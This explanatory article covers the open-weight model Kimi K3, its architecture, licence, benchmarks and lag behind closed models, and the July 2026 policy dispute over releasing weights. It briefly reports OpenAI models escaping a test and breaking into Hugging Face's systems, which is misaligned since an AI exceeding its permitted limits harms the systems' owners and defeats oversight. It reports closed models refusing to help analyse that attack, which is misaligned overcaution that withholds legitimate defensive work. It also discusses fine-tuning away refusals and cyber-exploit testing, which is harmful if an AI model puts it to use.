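# Kimi K3 and the Dispute over the Dangers of Open-Weight AI

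## What Kimi K3 is and what releasing its weights means

Kimi K3 is a large language model, a computer system that learns from huge amounts of text how to write, answer questions and program. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July 2026 and on 27 July put the complete trained model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, where anyone may download it. K3 came close in general ability to the best American systems, which their developers keep on their own servers. Officials, company leaders and commentators have argued since then over whether publishing models this capable is dangerous.

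### Weights and who controls them

A language model consists mainly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its guess at the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly in a way that would have made that guess better. After trillions of words, the numbers hold what the model has learned. The software needed to run them is small by comparison, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

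Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models, Claude and GPT, private. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can screen those requests, watch for suspicious accounts and shut them off, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control. Moonshot cannot see what people do with copies of K3 on their own machines, and it cannot recall those copies. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, but that for the same reason there is no gatekeeper to keep criminals from using it.

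A downloaded model still behaves as its developer trained it to, including any refusal of dangerous requests. The owner of a copy can change that behavior by fine-tuning, which means training the finished weights further on a much smaller set of new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, while someone else might use examples of complying with requests that the original refuses. Cheaper methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra numbers that adjust their effect. All of this costs a small fraction of training a model from scratch, which is why many smaller companies build on published models.

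### "Open weight" and "open source"

Programmers call software open source when its source code, the human-readable instructions behind the program, comes with a licence that lets anyone study, change and redistribute it. In the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who has built such models, uses "open weights" for models whose trained weights anyone can download and run, and "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code, so that others can replicate or study them. OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, is open source in this sense, while DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models are open weight. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the training data.

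Few prominent models meet the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a body that rules on which licences count as open source, and found that none described its training data as the definition requires. K3 is typical. NVIDIA (2026), which offers the model on a trial service, lists "undisclosed" for the amount of training data and for how Moonshot collected and labelled it.

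Moonshot is careful to call K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a note published on the day of the release, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) credited the company with consistently writing "open weight". Others use the terms more loosely. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) uses "open source" in its title, and users on K3's Hugging Face page were soon correcting one another about the term. *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, Bedor's widely shared defence of such releases, uses "open source" throughout but explains in a footnote that it means open weights.

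Readers of Bedor's post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, objected that part of the argument depends on the looser term "open source." One compared models like K3 to commercial software that buyers can run at home, where they have the binary, the form that machines execute, but have never seen the source code. Another disputed Bedor's response to the fear of Chinese propaganda, that the models are open source and any American who dislikes their slant is free to change it. This commenter wrote that people can train the models further but can't remove the existing training, and that building a realistic equivalent with different leanings would require the original data.

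The defenders replied that even the companies that build these models usually modify the finished weights rather than start again from the data. The GNU General Public License, one of the founding documents of free software, defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications, and they argued that for a language model, that form is the weights. An opponent answered that the preferred form is the weights together with the training pipeline and its tests.

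The defenders are mostly right about changing a model's behaviour, and the comparison with a binary understates what a person can do with weights. The objection matters when somebody wants to know how a behaviour got into the model, or whether the model has behaviours nobody has seen yet. Nobody can learn that by reading 2.8 trillion numbers the way a programmer reads code, and the training data would help. Bedor's shorthand therefore doesn't weaken the claim that published models are hard to suppress, but it makes inspecting and correcting them sound easier than it is.

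### How K3 works

With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model anyone had released. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* compares it with a DeepSeek model that has 1.6 trillion. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and K3 uses only some of its parameters for each one. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that splits most of the network into many small blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. In nearly all of K3's 93 layers, a small component called a router scores 896 experts for each token and sends the token to the 16 that score highest. Two further experts process every token.

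This design led to some confusion about how many of K3's parameters are active for any one token. *On Kimi K3*, a long review that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published before the weights were released, put the number at about 50 billion. He seems to have taken 16/896, or one fifty-sixth, of the 2.8 trillion total. The model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*), gives 104 billion, as does *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper that includes K3's published configuration.

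The dimensions on the model card show where the other half comes from. If each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, as is usual for this type of block, it has about 33 million parameters. Multiplying by 896 experts and 92 layers (one of the 93 layers has no experts) gives 2.72 trillion, nearly the whole model. Sixteen experts in each layer then account for about 49 billion active parameters, close to Zvi's figure. The remaining 55 billion or so are in parts that every token passes through, such as the two shared experts and the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it.

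Moonshot also changed K3's attention to let it handle long documents. Its context window, the amount of material it can take into account at once, is 1,048,576 tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. In ordinary attention, the model looks back at every earlier token each time it produces a new one, so the computation and memory required grow with the length of the text. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, Moonshot replaced this with a method called Kimi Delta Attention, which updates a fixed-size summary of the text as the model processes it. The other 24 layers still look back at every earlier token. A second change lets later layers draw selectively on the output of earlier ones. Moonshot says these changes, along with the larger number of experts and better training recipes, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, Kimi K2, at turning computing power into ability.

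### Who can run it

The router may select any expert for the next token, so a machine must keep all 2.8 trillion parameters in fast memory to run K3 at a useful speed, even though it uses fewer than 4% of them at each step. Moonshot trained the model to work with four-bit weights instead of the usual sixteen-bit ones. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes.

Willison noted that the actual download is 1.56 terabytes. Much of the difference comes from the number format, MXFP4, in which every block of 32 weights shares an extra eight-bit scaling factor. That raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest of the difference probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stores at higher precision.

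An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of calculation, with its own fast memory. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of the early ChatGPT years, has 80 gigabytes, so it takes twenty of them to hold K3's 1,560 gigabytes of weights. It takes twelve of the later H200, which has 141 gigabytes, or six chips of the B300 generation, which have 288 gigabytes each. A working system also needs memory for the text it is processing, and manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight. Nvidia tested K3 on eight B300-generation chips, which together hold about 2.3 terabytes and leave some 700 gigabytes free once the weights are loaded.

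That is close to the minimum. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends linking 64 or more accelerators. The higher number is for efficiency. A host with many customers can spread the experts over many chips and keep all the chips busy if the links between them are fast enough. A hobbyist would need 49 of the best gaming cards, which have 32 gigabytes of memory each, to hold the file.

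Anyone can download K3, but running it requires a data-centre server, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. Cloud companies also rent these servers by the hour, at prices that a university department, a start-up or a reasonably well-funded criminal group can afford. Most people who use K3 will go through a hosting company instead of running the model themselves. On the day of the release, seven such companies were already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A host can screen requests just as the developer of a closed model can, but each host decides whether to do so.

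### The licence

The weights come with legal conditions, which Moonshot has tightened since Kimi K2. That model, released in July 2025, used the MIT licence, a short and very permissive licence common in open-source software, with an added clause requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence is stricter for companies that sell access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

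The threshold applies to the group's whole revenue, whatever share comes from K3. The newsletter Interconnected called the figure "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot AI exempts people who use K3 through its own products or through hosts it has certified, and it disclaims all liability for what the model does. The clause does not apply to a bank that runs K3 for its own staff, because the bank is not selling model access.

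Anyone can download K3's weights, so one Hugging Face user overstated the case in calling it "not even open weights" because big hosts need permission. The clause requiring that permission would prevent K3 from being called open source even if Moonshot published its data, since the Open Source Initiative's definition forbids a licence to discriminate against a field of business. The clause matters less to the argument about danger, because it protects Moonshot's income from hosting and binds only people whom Moonshot can identify and sue.

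### How close K3 came to the best closed models

Moonshot conceded in its launch post that K3 "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and mentioned a "noticeable gap in user experience". The testing firm Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 below both models. At launch, K3 scored 57 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests into a single score, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for Sol. But developers who compared anonymous answers on the testing site Arena preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

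The model card gives a more uneven picture than the single score does. These are some of its results, in per cent:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions in many fields) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
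| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| SWE-Marathon (very long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

All three models score above 90% on the science questions, so that test is no longer useful for comparing them. K3 is well behind on the hard physics problems. It leads on SWE-Marathon, but Moonshot notes that Anthropic's safeguards passed the work to another model, a "fallback", on 35% of Fable 5's tasks, which may have lowered Fable 5's score. Moonshot also ran K3 at its highest effort setting throughout. Zvi pointed out that K3 at that setting typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol on similar tasks, and expected it to do somewhat worse in practice than on tests.

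People debating policy usually want the gap between open and closed models in months, because that is how long the rest of the world has to prepare before an ability that only a few companies control becomes available to everyone. The basic method is to find the first closed model that reached the open model's score and count the days between the two. Estimates for K3 ranged from about three months to about eight.

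The lowest estimate of the lag is 95 days, counted to the day the weights came out, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher and author Sebastian Raschka (2026). *Kimi K3*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggested three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating before. Zvi estimated at least four months and most likely six. He also inferred a six-month lag from a preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure from the research group Epoch AI. Zvi cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of eight months.

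Estimates of K3's lag differ partly because they measure different things. Greenblatt judged K3's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, by how well it does mathematics without writing out any steps. By that standard, K3 fell about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, both from 2025. Companies then train a model further to reason at length and use tools, and in this later phase Moonshot was much closer to the American companies. Zvi attributed some of that to copying from Claude's outputs, though Lambert thought copying had contributed little. Tests of finished products mostly reflect the later training, so they give shorter lags.

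The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models in general on seventeen benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model towards public questions, deliberately or not, and those who are behind and trying to build a reputation have more reason to. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that has followed the gap since 2023, uses a different set of tests for each period and sets the best score of the period to 100, because on a fixed set all models look equal once the leaders approach full marks.

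Estimates of how far K3 lags behind closed models also depend on which closed models count. Raschka counts only those the public could use. Zvi thought K3 was still solidly behind Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, a hundred days before K3, so he treated a hundred days as the minimum lag.

At launch, K3 seems to have been four to six months behind the frontier in general ability. Averages over several models fall at the lower end of that range. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, using data on how long a task a model can complete. The lag in hacking ability was longer, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October.

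### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the position in December 2026

K3 is no longer the strongest open-weight model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with more training, on its own service on 23 October. It put the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), on the Chinese technology site IT Home, gives the same parameter counts as K3, 2.8 trillion in total with 104 billion active. It also describes a large round of reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded.

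Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while the newest models from Google and OpenAI, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on 53. K3.1 Pro's score is lower than K3's 57 because Artificial Analysis had moved to a newer version of the index, and scores from different versions are not comparable. K3.1 Pro ranked lower on Agent Arena, where it came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall. That ranking is based on more than 17,500 real working sessions and takes account of users' praise, complaints and corrections, as well as failed commands.

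For comparisons over time, Raschka uses a separate Artificial Analysis measure, the Progress Index, which keeps one scale throughout. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337, the highest of any open-weight model, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The lag was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a stronger open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. If so, the lag behind the strongest existing systems is more than three months.

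## How the argument began and what Tom Bedor's post says

People began arguing about K3 before they could download it. For eleven days after the announcement, they could use it only through Moonshot, which stopped accepting new subscriptions within days because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Most of the positions below formed in that period and rest on test scores and guesses about how people would misuse a model like K3.

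### Alarm in the first days

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." As evidence, it cited K3's price and its rankings on the site Arena. K3 came first in Arena's test of website building. In the general text comparison, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best public model until June, and its price was 40% lower than Opus 4.8's. According to Zvi, Google's shares fell 4.4% that day and Nvidia's fell more than 2%. Zvi thought Axios was wrong to infer the end of the American lead from one site's rankings. He compared the mood to the panic over DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, and listed ten occasions between R1 and K3 that could have set off a similar panic.

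Chinese open-weight models were already popular. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported on 18 July that they held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use. None of the five came from Moonshot. In the same week, Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference. Lambert knew of no earlier public comment on the subject by a senior Chinese leader.

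David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been President Trump's first AI "czar" and still advised him as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He saw K3 as a reason to regulate American companies less. "This is concerning," he wrote on 17 July, complaining that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. In a statement for Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he also blamed "companies seeking regulatory capture", or trying to shape regulation to their own advantage. Axios suggested that he was answering Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

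### Ball's forecast and Sacks's reply

That weekend Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI who was now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, posted six observations about K3 on X. Zvi reproduces the post in full, and it is milder than its reputation. Ball called K3 a very good model, about equal in his programming sessions to the best public models of early 2026. He was surprised that the Chinese state let companies publish models this good, but added that he "might be fine" with the extra risk. He thought models like K3 probably made the world slightly more dangerous, though not enough for anyone to notice yet.

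Ball also argued that open-weight models discourage investment in AI and could lead to "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. Lambert thought much of the anger came from the word "communism", which Ball used without much explanation.

In the passage that mattered most for policy, Ball guessed that the Trump administration would eventually realise that its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. This would not require a ban, because each agency could issue guidance without the force of law, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin warning of possible backdoors. The guidance "needn't be that well justified", and banks and other regulated companies would then avoid the models. Ball added that the government should avoid frightening the big cloud companies into dropping the models, because start-ups would turn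 to less reputable hosts.

Many readers took this as a proposal. it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models* said that Ball "calls for regulations" against models like K3. Ball replied that he was making a forecast, not giving advice, and that he supported open models until AI became too dangerous for them, which he said would be a sad day. 凤凰网's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's story, includes this clarification. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) correctly read his statement as a prediction, but objected to the policy itself because it would protect American companies without requiring proof that the Chinese ones had sold below cost or done harm.

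The misreading was easy to make because Ball opened with "I would guess" but then explained how the plan could work and where its "happy middle ground" lay. Even Zvi, who defended him at length, called the prediction "a subtle hint" to the White House about how to carry out the plan. But Ball's record supports his own account. In 2024 he wrote that America would almost certainly need to lead in open-source AI, and also that frontier models might one day be too dangerous to publish. He now thought that day was approaching but had not come.

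Sacks responded as though OpenAI had made a request. He called the deliberate use of regulatory uncertainty as a weapon completely unacceptable, according to 凤凰网. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic already had a duopoly in AI model revenue and now wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. He wrote that they had revealed their intentions and that the rest of Silicon Valley should now say where it stood. Chamath Palihapitiya, a fellow investor and co-host of Sacks's podcast, wrote that the future belonged to open source.

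Ball's post doesn't support the charge of lobbying. Sacks had a stronger point about incentives, because OpenAI would gain if American companies stopped using Chinese models, whatever Ball meant. Ball replied to Sacks that several federal departments, NASA and Congress had already barred their staff from using Chinese AI, all under the current administration. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War, objected that Congress had restricted only DeepSeek's models and allowed waivers, and called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot". Ball then said he could no longer think aloud on X because people now treated his posts there as OpenAI's commercial speech.

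### The officials

Part of Ball's forecast seemed to come true in the week after the launch. Axios reported that the administration showed signs that it could ban the most advanced Chinese models. Parts of the government had tried to impose such limits before, but colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had stopped them. Another source described a milder plan to publicise possible backdoors and weak security in Chinese models. Zvi, who quotes the story, recognised this as the course Ball had predicted.

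Only unnamed sources spoke of a ban in these reports, and named officials were more cautious. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones and that the administration would look into them in the coming weeks. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that detailed safety standards for American models did not exist yet. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency regarded Chinese distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a form of intellectual property theft. The White House later accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's models.

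### The industry letter

On Friday 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter urging American policymakers to support open-weight models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in the first post on his new X account, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella shared it too. Nvidia's copy of the letter (2026) lists Meta, IBM, Palantir, Dell, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the first signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in Fortune.

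OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend, and Amazon and SpaceX also signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August. Microsoft's version of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gives a total of more than 270 on 3 August. Anthropic was not among them.

The signatories mainly argue that US leadership in AI depends more on wide use in factories, hospitals, schools and small businesses than on having the single best model. They say open weights help because organisations can build on a strong model without training one or paying top prices for routine work. Many companies can compete to improve and host the same model, and customers can keep their data and move to another supplier. The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets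 and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that closed models can also fail or be breached without outsiders noticing. They defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrower legal measures against unlawful copying.

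Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, observed that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot. TechRadar found the letter vague enough to read in several ways, which probably helps explain why so many signed it. A company can oppose "premature" restrictions and still support some later. Signing therefore committed OpenAI to very little, and it fits Ball's view that it was too early for limits.

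### Monday 27 July

Three days after the letter, Moonshot released the weights and software tools for running the model efficiently (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*). The same day, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that want regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

Anthropic also published its answer that day. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He said a ban on American businesses using open models would protect companies like his own from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with much of the industry letter but rejected its assumptions that open weights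 make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology as the case that worried him. Instead of a ban, he wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei's statement ruled out only a ban on open-weight models "as a category". Under Anthropic's earlier proposal, the government could still block the release of a particular model that failed its tests, and an open model might fail more easily because its developer can't monitor or withdraw it later. That would be a real restriction, but it differs from the protectionism that critics had accused Anthropic of seeking. Sacks was among those critics, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

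Another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July with signatures from 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research, so the letter was about the speed of development and only indirectly about who may have the weights.

### Who wanted what

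Almost nobody prominent publicly asked for a complete ban on open-weight models, and the bans that unnamed officials discussed would have applied only to Chinese ones. Yet people often describe the argument as a fight between supporters of open models and closed companies that want to ban them. The Axios headline *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* encouraged this view, although in the same article an OpenAI spokesperson says that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". OpenAI already had an open model, and it signed the industry letter days later.

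| Who | What they wanted | What they opposed |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Few rules, aimed at specific risks | Approval before release; deliberate regulatory uncertainty |
| Signatories of the industry letter | Public support for open models; targeted law against unlawful copying | "Premature restrictions" |
| Scott Bessent | The same standards for Chinese and American models | – |
| Dean Ball | Open models until they become too dangerous | A ban on Chinese models |
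| Dario Amodei | Chip controls, action against distillation, compulsory tests | A ban on open weights as a category |
| Lambert | Closed models a few months ahead; independent testing | Heavy regulation of open models |
| Zvi | Perhaps keeping Chinese models out of critical infrastructure | A ban on hosting Chinese models |

Several people worried about open weights but still rejected a ban. Lambert, whose newsletter later signed the letter, thought that even an open release of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model, would do relatively minor harm, though he admitted that this was hard to defend with so few public tests. He did not expect the same to be true of later models, so he wanted the best models to stay closed for some months before open ones caught up, to give people time to prepare. He argued that restricting Chinese models in America would leave Americans with models that refuse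 security work while foreigners used unrestricted ones to look for weaknesses.

Zvi was more worried. He gave a 10% chance that people would regret letting Moonshot release K3 and about a 2% chance that the release would turn out to be a rather serious mistake. He still thought it "deeply stupid" to stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models, since customers would go elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten predicted that if criminals did serious damage with open models, governments would panic and ban them long before the internet collapsed.

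Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the narrowing gap itself as the warning. In *Import AI 465*, published on 20 July, Clark (2026) described a "controllable frontier" and a "lawless openly diffused frontier" that were moving closer together. The programmer who blogs as antirez also feared an AI catastrophe, but saw the danger in a few unelected chief executives making decisions for everyone, wherever they worked and whether or not they published their weights.

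Commercial interest explains some of these positions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else has. Axios wrote in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* that how a company makes money can help predict its view of open weights. The researcher Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thought that interests largely drove the debate and hid its difficulties. The prediction works better for Nvidia than for Google and OpenAI, which signed even though they sell mostly closed models. Because both sides have strong commercial interests, those interests can't settle whether an argument is right.

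The public argument was mostly about when an open model becomes too dangerous to release, who should decide, and whether it matters that the developer is Chinese. People came closest to agreeing on testing. A Just Security article that favours regulating Chinese models over banning them described an apparent consensus between industry and government in favour of testing frontier models, including Chinese ones, before and after release.

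### Bedor's post

*The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* is an eight-minute read on Tom Bedor's personal site. It is undated, but it quotes Ball's post from the weekend of 18 July, and a copy from 23 July exists. Bedor therefore wrote it before the industry letter, Anthropic's statement and the release of the weights, when Ball's remarks were the most prominent comments on K3 from anyone at a closed lab.

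Bedor opens with the line about "AI communism" and responds with mock horror at the thought of free AI for everyone. He then says the frontier labs want to open Pandora's box under "responsible gatekeepers (toll collectors, preferably us!)", who would admit only their most profitable customers. He is joking about a real conflict of interest, but his summary of the opposing case is thin. He quotes only one person from a frontier lab, Ball, and leaves out Ball's remark that K3 might be safe enough to publish. Some days later, Amodei described harmless open models as a public good, which doesn't fit Bedor's summary either.

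Bedor begins with ordinary software. He explains that every commercial program is built on layers of free code, because companies gain by sharing the parts that don't set them apart and competing on the rest. Uber, for example, needs programming frameworks and tools for web traffic but has no reason to keep its own private versions. The frontier labs would like to keep AI models out of that shared layer, and Bedor leaves open whether they will succeed.

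Bedor also questions whether anyone could suppress open models. The American government tried to control encryption software in the 1990s, and he says it mainly inconvenienced Americans before giving up. A rule against Chinese models would also need a definition of "Chinese". He asks whether the word covers a model that a Chinese company distilled from American ones, or a Chinese model that an American has fine-tuned.

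Bedor also sees sources of open models outside China. Nvidia profits from demand for chips whichever models people run, and has published models itself. Start-ups such as Thinking Machines Lab expect to earn money from services around a free model. Large business customers will want cheap models that they can adjust, and Google and Meta might give models away to undercut OpenAI's new advertising business. Within days, the letter's list of signatories supported much of this account, since it included Nvidia, Meta and, soon afterwards, Google. However, signing a letter in support of open models takes far fewer resources than training one. In July Lambert judged Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines, to be strong but not in the same class as K3.

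Bedor then asks what the "AI race" is a race towards. He sees no finish line comparable to the first moon landing, only a technology that countries must absorb, and he thinks free models help them do that. He also answers three "bad arguments" about Chinese models. The first is the marketing professor Scott Galloway's charge that China is dumping AI as it dumped solar panels. Bedor replies that free software helps businesses that build on it. The second concerns propaganda, and he says Americans who dislike a model's propaganda can retrain it. The third is that somebody may have hidden a backdoor in the weights, and he says public access is the best way to find it. He ends by saying that open-source AI is coming whatever politicians and business leaders want.

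Bedor's post mentions K3 only in its first sentence, and the same defence would apply to a much weaker or much stronger model. Ball's, Amodei's and Lambert's answers all depend on capability, so the post does not address the question they disagree about.

Bedor also says almost nothing about misuse. He acknowledges that the labs call open models dangerous, but he never asks whether K3 could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and he doesn't mention that users can remove a model's refusals. He comes closest in the passage on backdoors, where he says that responsible people fix vulnerabilities while attackers exploit them, so limiting responsible people's tools helps only attackers. He offers no evidence for this claim about hacking, and it has no obvious equivalent in biology, where a software update can't protect people from a virus.

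### The reception on Hacker News

The post drew well over a hundred comments on Hacker News. Many readers sympathised with it, often because they distrusted the closed labs, and several accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to win favourable regulation. Others pointed to an incident earlier that month, in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had used an open-weight Chinese model to analyse the attack because closed models had refused to.

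Apart from the quarrel over the term "open source", the main objections were these:

- The post ignores the safety case for keeping weights private.
- Showing that nobody can stop open models does not show that they are harmless.
- Hidden behaviour in weights is hard to find, even for people who can inspect them.
- The race may have a finish line after all, if AI becomes a decisive weapon.
- The failure of the encryption controls does not prove that controlling a dangerous technology is wrong in principle.

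The user adahn made the safety case most clearly, arguing that a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up monitoring, the power to withdraw the model, and lasting safeguards. marcus_holmes replied that the owners of closed models can do the same harm and have shown that they care only about profit and control. adahn answered that governments can supervise a handful of companies more easily than hundreds of thousands of unknown users. marcus_holmes did not trust the American government to do even that, and mentioned that parts of the country still lack drinkable tap water.

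Bedor said in the discussion that he had touched on safety in the passages on backdoors and propaganda, and had kept it short because he did not see "a lot of daylight" between open and closed models on safety. Someone who appears to be Bedor also addressed whether his argument proved only that open models are unstoppable, replying that anyone who wants to stop them should explain how, and that attempts would strengthen bad actors relative to good ones.

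The second reply is a fair demand, and it would be decisive if every restriction were bound to fail. The first is much weaker, because open and closed models differ in monitoring, withdrawal and lasting safeguards. The companies that signed the industry letter agreed with Bedor about restrictions, but even they described the risks of open weights as "distinct".

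## Hacking: what Kimi K3 could do in tests

An attacker typically breaks into a computer system by finding a vulnerability, which is a flaw in its software, and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Both tasks used to require rare skills. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could write sophisticated exploits without human help, and it gave the model only to selected defenders. Critics of open weights fear that anyone will soon be able to download a model that can do the same. Astral Codex Ten describes the feared outcome as a world where "anyone can hack any site".

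The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, stated the fear more carefully that July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, so releasing one that is very good at hacking creates what AISI calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Whether this argument applies to K3 depends on how good K3 is at hacking.

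Criminals would also gain privacy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe describes criminal hacking as an economy of specialists who sell access to victims, handle payments and trade in attack tools. No single task holds most of them back, but an unmonitored AI agent could help with many of their tasks. One person could direct a team of such agents through the stages of a break-in, checking on them occasionally. Anthropic has documented attackers using Claude in roughly this way, which it could do because they were using its servers.

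### The joint British and American assessment

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, and updated it on 12 August. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted.

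The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs inside web pages. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to exploit it in increasingly serious ways. It first tries to reach the faulty code and make it crash, then to read and change memory that should be off limits, and then to control which instructions the program carries out next. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which means that the attacker can run any code on the target. TechInformed counts 16 graded abilities. A model earns credit for partial progress, so K3 could score 32% without achieving arbitrary code execution.

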